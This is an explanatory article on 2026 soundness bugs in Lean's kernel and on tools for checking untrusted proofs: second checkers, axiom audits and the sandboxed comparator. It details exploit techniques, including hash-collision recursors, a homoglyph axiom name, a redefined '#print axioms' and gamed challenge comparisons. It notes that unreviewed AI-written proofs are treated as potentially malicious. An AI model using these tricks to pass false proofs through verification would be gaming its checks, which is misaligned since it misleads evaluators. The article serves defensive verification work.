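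The exploit uses the comparison in an inductive type with a constructor called `step`. The type of one `step` argument is a small computation that simplifies to the inductive type itself only if A equals C. During the first pass, the hashes collide, the computation goes through, and the kernel treats the argument as recursive, so it needs an induction hypothesis. During the second pass, the computation gets stuck and the kernel treats the argument as non-recursive. As a result, the finished recursor's type specifies four arguments for the `step` case, but its rule supplies three.

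Because the arguments are shifted by one place, the exploit can build an expression that the kernel treats as a proposition but that computes to `Bool`, whose members are `true` and `false`. By proof irrelevance, any two members of a proposition are equal, so `true` equals `false`, and `False` follows.

Treating A and C as equal or as different would probably have been safe if the kernel had done so consistently. If it had always treated them as different, it would have rejected the declaration, as the affected versions did once one of the hashes stopped colliding. If it had always treated them as equal, both halves of the recursor should have included the induction hypothesis.

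Exporting the proof did not protect against the bug, because exported files contain the declaration and an affected kernel that read one generated the same broken recursor. The Arena lists versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 of the official kernel as affected, as well as the nightly build of 1 August. Nanoda, which builds recursors in its own way, rejected the proof.

The fix, #14806, replaces the groups with a record of the pairs the kernel has compared. The kernel now reports A and C as equal only if it has compared A with C and found them equal, regardless of their hashes or what it looked at before. Another change, #14808, makes the kernel check each recursor after generating it. It previously installed them unchecked, on the assumption that its output was correct.

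### The other August bugs

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* exploits the cache flaw in a second way. Colliding hashes lead the kernel to accept a type as a proposition in one place, while differing hashes stop it from recognizing the same type as a proposition elsewhere. The exploit then projects a Boolean out of a proof, as the July exploit with `imax 1 0` did.

This worked partly because of another bug. The kernel computed a term's type to decide whether the term was a proposition. If the computation got stuck, the kernel treated the term as not a proposition instead of rejecting it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* exploits this bug without using the cache. Fix #14807 makes the kernel require a definite answer. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted a bogus proof based on it, according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1.

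The developers had to apply that fix twice because another kernel file contained its own copy of the old check, next to a comment that the code should call the shared version. Selsam also submitted an exploit, generated by OpenAI's internal models, that uses no projections. As Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* explains, it extracts the data through recursors and ends by producing a member of the empty type.

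The last of the eight bugs is in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs and for the official kernel. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count had 32 bits, so an input that created enough references could overflow it and make the runtime free memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. Since #14838, a count that overflows stays frozen and the object is never freed. The developers do not say whether this exploit would get through comparator, but checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were safe from it.

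Lean's developers also stopped using old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in them could produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of these versions. By default, the kernel now also refuses to compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB, so it avoids sizes at which few people have tested GMP.

Other runtime bugs do not count as kernel bugs. In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a buffer overflow in the runtime, found by fuzzing a formally verified compression program (feeding it masses of generated inputs). On 9 September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. The firm's staff had found an error in the function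 that extracts substrings while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6. They noted that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

| Bug | Found by | What went wrong | Fixed in | Survives export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted number | Hanson | Negative integer passed off as a natural number | SafeVerify, 5 January | no |
| #14484 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Free variable left in an opaque declaration | 4.32.1 | no |
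| #14576 (Collatz) | Kumar, with AI assistance | Argument of a nested type never checked | 4.32.2 | yes |
| Fixed by #14607 (possible soundness bug) | Selsam, with OpenAI's security model | More gaps in the checks for free variables | 4.33.0 | no |
| Fixed by #14609 | Selsam, with the same model | Hole in the module system | 4.33.0 | no |
| Fixed by #14613 | Selsam, with the same model | Proposition at level `imax 1 0` not recognized | 4.33.0 | yes |
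| Fixed by #14616 | Selsam, with the same model | Clash with the kernel's internal names | 4.33.0 | no |
| Fixed by #14806 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Result of an equality check depended on hashes | 4.33.1 | yes |
| Fixed by #14807 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Stuck computation taken to mean "not a proposition" | 4.33.1 | yes |
| Fixed by #14838 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Reference count overflowed | 4.33.1 | not stated |

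### Is the kernel unreliable, or are its bugs running out?

These bugs are strong evidence that Lean's kernel was less reliable before August than people thought. The case for trusting it rested largely on its small size, yet at least four serious bugs had been there since February or earlier, and nobody reported them until people began searching with strong models. The test for whether something is a proposition also failed twice, in July because of an odd spelling and in August because of a stuck computation, and the second repair missed a copy of the faulty code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions the view that Lean "could well have more" soundness bugs and that a Lean check therefore tells us little, but says the truth is more subtle.

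The record doesn't show that Lean is worse than other proof assistants. Paulson, who doesn't favor Lean, notes that Isabelle and many others have had soundness bugs too. For all he knows, someone will discover a very serious new one tomorrow. Stérin's model found more such bugs in Rocq than in Lean. Nobody seems to have searched the other systems as hard as OpenAI searched Lean.

The more hopeful reading is that a short program contains a limited number of errors, and that AI is finding them quickly. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager published in September, co-author Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, makes a similar argument. He says that "Lean is finite", meaning that only so many kinds of things can happen inside it, so there are only so many places to hide an exploit. He is talking about detecting exploits, but the same reasoning applies to the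 errors themselves.

The order of the discoveries is some evidence that the easy bugs are being found first. Most of the July bugs were plain omissions, such as a check that the kernel ran on definitions but not on opaque declarations. Of the three August bugs, one required hashes that collided in one pass but not the next, and another required 18 GB of memory and an overflowing counter. In exported form, "rec-missing-ih" is about 5,500 lines long, compared with about 1,100 for the Collatz exploit. But the series is short, and the remaining August bug didn't require such unusual conditions.

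A bigger difficulty is that a search can find nothing either because no bugs are left or because the searcher isn't good enough to find them, and the second was true in March. To tell whether few bugs remain, one would want to know how much searching each new bug took and whether stronger models were still finding more. A count of bugs doesn't show either, and it is not even clear whether OpenAI's models found all of theirs in deliberate searches.

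Changes to the kernel can also introduce new bugs. Arthur Adjedj is now renovating it, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the work Breitner is doing alongside to ensure that the changes don't add any. Thomas expects more soundness bugs, as does his opponent in the wager. De Moura evidently did too when he wrote "This is going to keep happening" in a comment that Openwall (2026) quoted on 2 August.

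Still, the kernel is very likely more reliable now than it was in February, because its developers have fixed every bug in the table that was their responsibility and added checks around several of them. In late November, version 4.35.0 rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, including the July and August exploits described above. A kernel should at least pass a public test of known exploits, and passing gives little evidence about unknown ones.

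In the same results, version 4.35.0 also accepts the suite's export of Mathlib, so the theorems in it did not depend on any of the bugs fixed by then. This is consistent with the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.34.0, according to which all of the August bugs need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who only check their own work.

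## What a second, independent checker adds

Someone judging a proof from an untrusted source can also run it through a second checker, which other people wrote to enforce the same rules. A bad proof that exploits a bug in the official kernel then gets through only if the second checker accepts it too. Kumar's disproof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, and people disagree about how useful a second checker is.

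### Rechecking an exported proof

A program called lean4export writes the theorem to a text file, together with every definition, axiom and earlier theorem it depends on. The second checker reads the file and type-checks each declaration again. The file contains the terms that tactics and metaprograms produced but not their code, so nothing in it runs.

The format splits each term into numbered entries that refer to earlier entries. A simplified export of the small theorem `t1`, that p implies q → p, looks like this:

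```
1   Prop
2   variable 1
3   fun (_ : #2) => #2
4   fun (_ : #2) => #3
5   fun (_ : #1) => #4
6   fun (_ : #1) => #5
7   variable 3
8   (_ : #2) → #7
9   (_ : #2) → #8
10  (_ : #1) → #9
11  (_ : #1) → #10
theorem t1: statement #11, proof #6
```

A variable's number is the number of enclosing arguments to skip, counting outwards from the nearest. Entry 2 is `variable 1`, which skips one, so it refers to the proof of p at the end of entry 3 but to p itself in entry 4. The checker computes the type of entry 6 and compares it with entry 11, as Lean's kernel would.

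Real exports use JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and are much longer. In Breitner's thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) on the Lean community's chat, Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of the theorem that n plus the successor of m is the successor of n + m. Its proof in Lean is one short line. The export of Mathlib in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* is 5.9 GB, with about 112 million lines.

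An exported file also contains the recursor of each inductive type. Because anyone could have edited the file, a checker has to build its own recursor from the constructors and compare the two. Nanoda once compared the file's recursor rules with themselves by mistake, so it accepted any rules. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an exploit in which the recursor for the natural numbers returns the result for zero whatever the number is. Nanoda had correct arithmetic built in for specific numbers but used the false rule for variables, and that mismatch makes it possible to prove `False`.

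The second checker's result applies only to the exported file. If lean4export exported the wrong theorem, or the checker misread the file, a passing check would not be evidence that the theorem the reader had in mind was proved.

### Nanoda and lean4lean

Bailey started nanoda to learn how Lean works. Posting as Chris B, he announced it for an earlier version of Lean in *Another Lean type checker* (2019). In *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)* (January 2024), he reported that it was up to date with Lean 4 and shared the first draft of the book, *Type Checking in Lean 4*. The Lean FRO supported this work, so although the main check on Lean's kernel uses independent code, its funding is not entirely independent.

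Nanoda is also faster than the official kernel. It checks Mathlib in about 16 minutes of processor time, while the official kernel takes about 34. Bailey explained in Breitner's thread that nanoda can use simpler data structures because it only has to do one thing.

Carneiro's lean4lean is less independent. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which introduced it, argues that Lean needs external checkers again to give satisfactory grounds for trusting its soundness. The paper concedes that there are reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean, but writing lean4lean in Lean lets Lean users inspect how it handles a term. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ code, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation".

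Lean4lean also rejects 7 of the 150 valid proofs in the Kernel Arena. These rejections can't make a false theorem pass, but they mean that when two checkers disagree, the bug may not be in the official kernel, and someone has to find out which program is wrong.

### What the Kernel Arena tests

Breitner opened the Arena in January 2026 to test whether checkers can tell if the proof in an exported file is valid. By late February five checkers were taking part, including a deliberately simple one of his own, and he offered a drink to anyone who found a flaw in it. He reported that writing the tests had already exposed errors in nanoda and lean4lean.

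By the end of November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL, TeX and x86 assembly. It ranks them first by how many of the 97 invalid proofs they wrongly accept, then by how many valid proofs they wrongly reject. Fifteen entries reject all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accept none but give no verdict on some, and the remaining nine accept between one and six.

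Some of the 36 entries share a design. The official kernel appears as both a release and a nightly build, and a Rust checker called kefir appears as both an ordinary program and a version compiled for web browsers.

A recorded rejection also doesn't always mean that the checker found a fault in the proof. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, the Arena can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, so it counts both as rejections. In an earlier set of results, the experimental checker sonanoda got credit for rejecting a proof of `False`, but its error message was about a missing field in the first line of the file, and it had not examined the proof. A crash like this is safe in the sense that nobody takes it for approval, but a later version that reads the file properly might accept the proof.

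### Has an independent checker caught anything?

On 30 July, Paulson wrote that he was "not aware of a single instance" in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compares stored proof terms to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either.

The joke reflects a different way of building a proof assistant. In the tradition Paulson works in, the programming language ensures that the only way to create a theorem is to apply the kernel's rules. The program therefore doesn't need to store the proof steps, but without them a second checker has no record of the proof to check.

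De Moura had taken the opposite view in March, when he wrote that independent checkers had caught real bugs, including one in 2022. On 1 August, two days after Paulson's post, de Moura added that nanoda had caught all the further errors OpenAI's model had found in the kernel.

The 2022 case is weak evidence for what today's checkers can do, because nobody had a complete second checker for Lean 4 that year. Bailey announced in January 2024 that nanoda had caught up with Lean 4, and *Lean4Lean*, first posted that March, presents lean4lean as the first complete Lean 4 checker besides the official one. A partial checker could still have exposed a bug in 2022, as could the close reading of the official code that writing a checker requires. Older versions of Lean also had external checkers.

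De Moura's claim about the OpenAI errors is better supported, but narrower than it seems. Of the six fixes that came out of the model's work, only #14613 is known to have closed a soundness bug that survives export. The official kernel could have stopped the other exploits by rechecking the exported file. Catching the bug that #14613 fixed, an error in recognizing propositions, required a different program, and nanoda rejected the bad proof.

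Nanoda's results on the August bugs were more mixed. It rejected "rec-missing-ih", but it shared the stuck-computation bug and accepted a false proof because of it. De Moura's statement was true when he made it but would have been false three weeks later.

At least two of the official kernel bugs that survive export were not in nanoda. One was, and for the Collatz bug the outcome depended on the version of nanoda. Paulson's claim no longer holds if "detected" means that a checker rejected a proof the kernel had accepted. It may still hold if "detected" means that a disagreement between checkers led to the bug's discovery. People found the July and August bugs by searching the official kernel with AI models, and no account of those bugs attributes the discovery to such a disagreement. The first meaning is the one that matters to a reader with a suspicious proof, because anyone who ran nanoda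 on a proof that exploited #14613 before the fix would have had a warning.

The record also makes nanoda look somewhat better than it is, because most of the searching targeted the official kernel. An exploit built to fool one program will often fail on another. When Stérin searched several checkers in March, he found two soundness bugs in nanoda and none in the official kernel. These may be the recursor-rule mistake and another bug covered by the Arena's tests, in which nanoda in effect accepted that 1 is at most 0 when comparing the levels of two types. With the projection bug from July and the stuck computation from August, nanoda had at least four soundness bugs of its own. It is useful because its bugs are mostly different from the official kernel's, rather than because it has fewer.

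A second checker also takes little computing time. Rechecking nearly 300,000 theorems took sixteen minutes of processor time, and most people only want to recheck one. Paulson's objection to the resources needed to keep proof terms in the first place is stronger, but it concerns how to design a kernel.

### Why checkers fail together

A second checker helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. The most obvious reason for two checkers to have the same errors is shared code. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its handling of inductive types was ported from Lean's kernel. It also runs on Lean's runtime, so it was presumably exposed to the reference count overflow that #14838 fixed.

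However, a port doesn't inherit everything. In the late-August results of Lean Kernel Arena, lean4lean rejected "rec-missing-ih", probably because the exploit depends on details such as the hashes of terms and the numbering of free variables, which a rewrite in another language can easily change.

Some checkers are related to nanoda instead. Sonanoda is a fork, meaning that its author started from a copy of nanoda's code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes nanobruijn as another fork, which handles variables differently. A fork starts with all the original's bugs, and later fixes reach it only if someone copies them over. The names of still-nanoda, sokonanoda and nanoclo suggest the same origin, but a name is weak evidence. Sokonanoda may also share code with a checker called mathgraph, since they finish Mathlib within half a second of each other, at about 88 and 87 seconds,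 and their times match closely on most of the other large libraries.

Kiota, on the other hand, is a new program, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as "Not a nanoda fork". It also recomputes some information about recursors that the file already supplies, so a false entry there can't cause it to reach a wrong result. Other things being equal, someone who already uses the official kernel and nanoda would gain more from adding kiota than sonanoda.

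Two checkers with no code in common can still have the same error if their developers misunderstand Lean's rules in the same way. Those rules are only partly written down, and Breitner acknowledged in February that "The specification for external checkers is not clear". On the Arena's first day, Nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions, and Hanson asked whether this mattered. Breitner replied that nobody could use this to prove `False`, but that the official kernel did check for it and there was little other guidance. Bailey then added the check to Nanoda.

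This is a sensible way to settle harmless details, but it means people correct checkers to match the official kernel they are meant to check. If the kernel is wrong, an author who copies its behaviour copies the error. The stuck computation may be an example, although Bailey could have made the same assumption without looking at the official code.

The Arena has 30 tests of doubtful cases with no set correct answer. One covers the parameters of nested types that Adjedj asked about in July. The official kernel now rejects that test, while nanoda and lean4lean accept it.

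Programs can also fail on the same proofs simply because part of the job is hard. These are the nine entries that still accepted invalid proofs at the end of November:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Of these, about nested types |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | 0 |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 1 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 1 |
| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | 0 |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 1 |
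| rpylean | Python | 4 | 1 |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | 4 |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 5 |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 3 |

Judging by their names, only five of the 97 invalid proofs are specifically about nested inductive types, yet they account for 16 of the 29 wrong acceptances. Related programs such as the two metaleans inflate that count, but six entries in five languages accept the same one of these proofs. The Collatz bug was also in the official kernel's handling of nested types. These shared failures make nested types a good starting point for an attacker who wants to fool two checkers at once.

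Old versions are the last common cause, and the easiest to fix. After the episode, de Moura advised people who rely on a second checker to keep both programs current. The Lean developers now update the copy of nanoda in their online proof checker daily. But even a current version may still have the bug. In late November, metalean-fast still accepted the Collatz exploit, four months after the official kernel and nanoda had stopped accepting it.

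Whether a second checker catches a bad proof can depend on which checker it is. In late August rpylean and another checker, nyaya, also accepted "rec-missing-ih", as did a program that reads the file without checking it. Someone who had paired version 4.33.0 of the official kernel with rpylean would have seen both accept a proof of `False`, while nanoda or lean4lean would have rejected it. Rpylean and nyaya may have accepted it because they took the broken recursor from the file instead of building their own. By November rpylean rejected the proof and nyaya was no longer on the list.

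### Honest errors and deliberate ones

Some invented numbers show what independence is worth. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a thousand of the proofs that contain an honest error. Given a million such proofs, the first checker accepts 1,000. If the second checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's, it accepts one in a thousand of those, which leaves a single proof:

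1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that 10 of the first checker's 1,000 mistakes come from something the two programs share, such as a misread rule. The second checker accepts all 10, plus about one of the other 990, so about 11 bad proofs in a million get through instead of one. If half of the mistakes are shared, about 500 get through, so the second checker only halves the risk.

Multiplying the two checkers' error rates gives the chance that a faulty proof picked at random will pass both. Even when the checkers share nothing, this doesn't measure the risk from someone who is trying to cheat, because an attacker doesn't pick at random. If one faulty proof in a million passes both checkers, the attacker looks for that one, and once they find it, it passes every time. The risk depends on whether such a proof exists and how hard it is to find, not on how rare it is.

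The search can be quick. Both checkers are public, so an attacker can test each attempt in private and submit only the one that works. According to the results Lean lists for the Collatz exploit, the official kernel takes about 31 milliseconds to check the file and nanoda takes about 2. At that rate, one processor can run a million files of the same size through both checkers in about nine hours. A capable model can narrow the search by reading the source code of both checkers and working out what each fails to verify.

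Because the official kernel ignored one argument in Kumar's proof, that argument could be anything nanoda would accept. The attacker had to find one more bug because of the second checker, but this did not make the attack a thousand times harder.

De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. Needing two bugs does make an attack harder, though one person with an AI model managed it. Other pairs of bugs would be harder to combine. In "rec-missing-ih", for example, the official kernel doesn't ignore any part of the declaration that nanoda rejects, so there is no obvious place to hide something that would exploit a bug in nanoda. An attacker would need a nanoda bug that affects the same declaration, and there may not be one.

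Someone who plants a false proof can also test it against every checker that exists at the time, but not against later versions, which readers can run on the same exported file. The Arena's copy of the Collatz exploit came from Lean 4.29.1, and version 4.35.0 of the kernel reads and rejects it.

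## Checking axioms and isolating untrusted proofs

A second checker doesn't solve every problem with a proof from a stranger. The proof may depend on an extra axiom, which Lean's rules allow, so both checkers will accept it. The file may also prove a different theorem from the one the reader asked about, or contain code that attacks the reader's computer before checking begins. Lean users look for unwanted axioms with an axiom audit. If they distrust the author, they can use comparator, which also compares the theorem with a trusted statement and isolates the author's code.

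### What an axiom audit finds

To run an audit, a user writes `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Lean collects the name of every declaration that the statement and the proof term mention, looks inside those declarations for further names, and continues until it finds nothing new. It reports the axioms it met along the way. For example:

```
theorem step (n : Nat) : n < 2 ^ n := sorry
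theorem five : 5 < 2 ^ 5 := step 5

#print axioms five
-- 'five' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The proof of `five` contains no `sorry`, and Lean's editor puts blue double check marks next to it to show that the kernel has accepted the theorem. The audit follows the reference to `step` and finds the gap there. The theorem is true, since 5 is less than 32, but nobody has proved it yet.

A clean result lists nothing beyond the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Any other axiom needs an explanation, but it may be legitimate. For instance, a mathematician might deliberately assume a published theorem that nobody has formalized, and readers can then decide whether to accept that assumption.

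The audit itself has had a bug. It used to skip the contents of axioms, so it missed any axiom it could reach only through another one. According to release notes in The Lean Language Reference, it could therefore omit `Lean.trustCompiler`, the axiom that showed that a proof relied on compiled code.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

Proving some theorems requires a long calculation, such as checking that a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation by simplifying terms, but this is often slow. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom, so the kernel never repeats the calculation.

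The proof then depends on Lean's compiler. Programmers have also supplied faster replacements for many library functions, and the proof depends on each replacement giving the same results as the original definition. Up to version 4.28.0, every such proof listed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has created a separate axiom for each computation, as an earlier edition of *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference explains. A reader can now see which results a proof takes from compiled code.

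The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September used a replacement that gave a different result. The function `String.Pos.Raw.extract` cuts a slice out of a string. When someone asks for a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position, the definition in Lean's logic returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. The proof evaluated the same slice both ways:

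```
slice = ""                           (ordinary evaluation)
slice = "a truly marvelous proof"    (native_decide)
```

Together, these equations make an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem follows from the contradiction.

Lean's editor showed check marks, but the audit revealed the problem by listing `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` alongside the three standard axioms. This extra axiom asserts the result of the compiled computation. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists two repairs to the function, one for a memory error and one for the mismatch between its definition and its compiled code. The developers merged the first about three hours after the report and the second within five days.

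An axiom from `native_decide` warrants a closer look but doesn't prove cheating. Lean's developers consider compiled code generally trustworthy when a tactic written in good faith uses it for a specific purpose, as `bv_decide` does for statements about fixed-length binary numbers. Unrestricted use is riskier because the author of a proof can look for any function whose compiled version behaves differently from its definition. External checkers can't verify the compiled results because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

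### How a false proof passes the audit

An axiom check of the Collatz disproof finds no problem, because the kernel accepted a malformed term as an ordinary proof. The check lists a proof's reliance on the compiler, which Trail of Bits exploited, but not its reliance on the kernel, which Kumar exploited. Lean has no axiom stating that the kernel works correctly, and every theorem would depend on such an axiom if it existed.

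Someone who can run code in the reader's Lean session doesn't need a kernel bug to get a clean audit. In September 2023 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted a one-word proof of `False`, `falso`, on the Lean community's chat, and the audit reported that the theorem "does not depend on any axioms". Buzzard asked what he could do if he finished his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and somebody accused him of cheating this way. Oliver Nash replied that there had to be trust somewhere, in this case in the people whose code changes Lean's record of accepted declarations.

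The audit reads that record, and a metaprogram in the same session can write to it. Lean also lets users redefine its commands, so a metaprogram can replace `#print axioms` with a version that always prints a clean result.

An author can even fool a careless reader without any metaprogram:

```
axiom prοpext : False
theorem oops : False := prοpext

#print axioms oops
-- 'oops' depends on axioms: [prοpext]
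```

The first vowel in this `prοpext` is a Greek omicron, which Lean permits in names. The listing is correct, but on most screens it looks the same as a listing of the harmless standard axiom. A program that compares the names character by character will detect the difference.

### Checking against a trusted statement

lean4checker guards against some of these tricks by reading Lean's compiled files and sending every declaration through the kernel again in a new process. It should catch a theorem that a metaprogram added to the record without a check. But it doesn't validate the format of the compiled files, which is why it accepted Hanson's corrupted number in January. Henrik Böving explained at the time that such a tool maps the file into its own memory and follows any pointers it contains, so a malicious file can mislead it.

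Nor does lean4checker know which theorem the reader wanted. Suppose someone defines a step of the Collatz process like this:

```
def collatz_next (n : Nat) : Nat := n
```

Under this definition, 2 stays at 2 and never reaches 1, so the negation of the "conjecture" has an easy and valid proof. The theorem looks the same as the real one, the kernel accepts it, and the audit is clean. A reader might notice this definition at the top of a short file, but would find it much harder to notice a line buried in a long project that changes the meaning of `+` and leaves the definition of `collatz_next` looking correct.

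The remedy is to get the statement from someone other than whoever wrote the proof. In 2025, Jason Rute argued on the Lean chat for a tool that would check whether an untrusted party's proof proves a reference theorem written by someone else. He suggested using it to grade students, judge competitions, pay bounties and evaluate AI agents.

SafeVerify compares a submission with a trusted reference file. However, it loads compiled files as lean4checker does, and Rute pointed out in November 2025 that it trusts any file the submission imports. LeanParanoia looks for known exploits without using a reference file. Its developers warn on its Reservoir page that it "cannot guarantee complete soundness" and recommend a tool that uses a trusted statement for critical proofs.

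### How comparator works

Comparator is the Lean developers' tool for this purpose. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, they wrote it to judge proofs by language models in the AIMO competitions, which are mathematics contests for AI. It began as a separate program and is now also part of Lake, Lean's standard build tool, where users run it with `lake comparator`.

The person who wants a proof first writes a challenge file. For the Collatz disproof, it would contain the correct definitions of `iter` and `collatz_next`, followed by the theorem with its proof left out:

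```
theorem collatz_false :
    ¬ ∀ n, n > 0 → ∃ k, iter k collatz_next n = 1 := sorry
```

A short configuration file specifies `collatz_false` as the theorem to prove and lists the permitted axioms, usually the three standard ones. The proof's author supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a complete proof.

Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can do to the rest of the computer. It needs one because building a Lean file runs the file's metaprograms. The current sandbox, bubblewrap, makes system files read-only, hides users' home directories and lets the code write only to the project's build directory. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lake*, the network is available only while Lake fetches the project's dependencies. The sandbox is meant to stop a malicious file from stealing data, replacing the checker or rewriting the challenge.

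The next step exports the solution's declarations to text. Comparator treats the compiled files as hostile and never loads them into its own memory, so Hanson's trick fails here. Lean's release note for version 4.32.1 confirms that Hulin's July exploit fails here too.

Comparator then compares the two statements. Every declaration that the trusted statement uses, directly or through other definitions, must be the same in the solution. This check rejects a `collatz_next` that returns its input or relies on a doctored `+`. Comparator also compares the built-in declarations that the kernel treats specially, whether or not the statement uses them.

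Comparator then checks the axioms in the exported proof against the challenge author's list of permitted names, so redefining the `#print axioms` command has no effect and a name spelled with the Greek omicron doesn't match. A proof that contains a hidden `sorry` or uses `native_decide` fails unless the challenge author has permitted the axiom it relies on.

Finally, comparator sends the exported declarations through Lean's kernel and any other checkers in the configuration, including declarations that a metaprogram added without a check. In the standalone version, the official kernel runs inside comparator's own process, outside the sandbox. Comparator's developers argue that this should be safe because an exploit could at worst make the kernel accept a bad proof, and the same exploit would work on a kernel in a separate process. The argument is convincing for the verdict but less so for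 the computer's security, because a memory error like the reference count overflow fixed in August might in principle let a proof do other damage.

### Why bug #14576 got through

Only the last step could have stopped Kumar's proof. Its metaprogram only had to create a malformed declaration, which the sandbox allows and the export preserves. It didn't have to attack the computer or alter the kernel's memory. The theorem was the negation of the Collatz conjecture, and the proof used no forbidden axioms.

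The remaining safeguard was the recheck, but Comparator's sample configuration had nanoda turned off, so a user who copied it relied on the official kernel alone. Turning nanoda on would have helped only if the user had a version with the fix from a few days earlier. Lean's release note for the patched kernel urged anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

The developers had always excluded kernel bugs from what comparator could stop. Before its release in October 2025, someone asked on the Lean chat whether it would be robust to known attacks "short of a bug in the kernel", and was told that it would and that adding other kernels would be quite easy. In December, Rute wanted people to test comparator thoroughly before anyone had to rely on it.

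De Moura reports that after the episode, the developers turned nanoda on by default at comparator.live, the online version with the daily nanoda updates. The command-line version can now run more checkers. With `--paranoid`, a proof must pass Lean's kernel and all five external checkers that come with Lean: nanoda, lean4lean, leanchecker-paranoid, con-leche and con-ron.

The six checkers are not fully independent. The option can also block a valid proof, because one checker's rejection is enough to block it and lean4lean is sometimes too strict. That risk seems acceptable for someone about to pay a bounty, who can investigate the disagreement first.

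However, `lake comparator` runs only the official kernel unless the challenge's author adds an external checker to the configuration. Users who keep this default are as exposed to the next bug of this kind as comparator's users were in July.

### What comparator takes for granted

Comparator's verdict is only meaningful if the challenge's author trusts every file the challenge imports, as well as the project's Lake configuration and dependencies. The benchmark lean-eval runs submissions through comparator and nanoda. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, solutions may import certain large libraries, but problem statements may not, so a mistake in one of those libraries can't change what a problem means.

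The build also has to start clean, because if the user has already compiled the untrusted solution outside the sandbox, its code may have altered the challenge. Boris Alexeev, who checks the proofs he uploads, either by hand or with his own script, objected in December 2025 that he often works on parts of a solution for a long time before it is finished and compiles them along the way. He could copy the finished files to a clean machine, but people will be tempted to skip that extra step.

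The sandbox may itself have bugs. The standalone version of comparator used a different sandbox, landrun, and its users had to add a further restriction to guard against a known vulnerability. Bubblewrap runs only on Linux. On other systems, users can turn the sandbox off with `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`, but the untrusted code then runs with all their permissions, and the developers warn that the result is not trustworthy.

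Asking for the exported proof instead of the source avoids the need to run a stranger's code. Comparator can check the exported file directly, and someone with more computing power can produce it, which is useful for very large proofs. The result applies to the exported file, not to any source code that came with it.

Eric Wieser noted that the same source text can produce different internal terms in different files, so a strict comparison may reject an honest proof of a theorem that a mathematician would consider identical. A comparison can also accept an answer it should not when a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. In an example from Reservoir, the challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and its author expects the answer "true" or "false". A solver can instead answer with the Riemann hypothesis and prove that it is equivalent to itself.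 Comparator accepts this, so its developers require a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge has such a blank.

### Lean's official guidance

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the newest edition of The Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. An honest author is trying to produce a valid proof but may make mistakes, including in metaprograms. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system.

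The developers put "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious category. This makes sense even without harmful intent, because someone who hasn't read the output can't tell an honest attempt from an exploit, and treating the file as hostile takes little extra effort.

The developers consider the editor's check marks sufficient for everyday work. The axiom audit adds protection against unfinished proofs and custom axioms elsewhere in a project, and lean4checker adds protection against metaprograms that bypass the kernel. If a proof could be malicious, the developers now recommend "always using" comparator.

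This recommendation is stronger than the earlier ones. An older edition of *Validating a Lean Proof* reserved comparator for "high risk scenarios", such as proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions. The version of comparator it described ran only the official kernel. A later edition added unaligned AI to the examples and told users to turn on external checkers. Combined with the definition of malicious code, the new wording covers every AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed.

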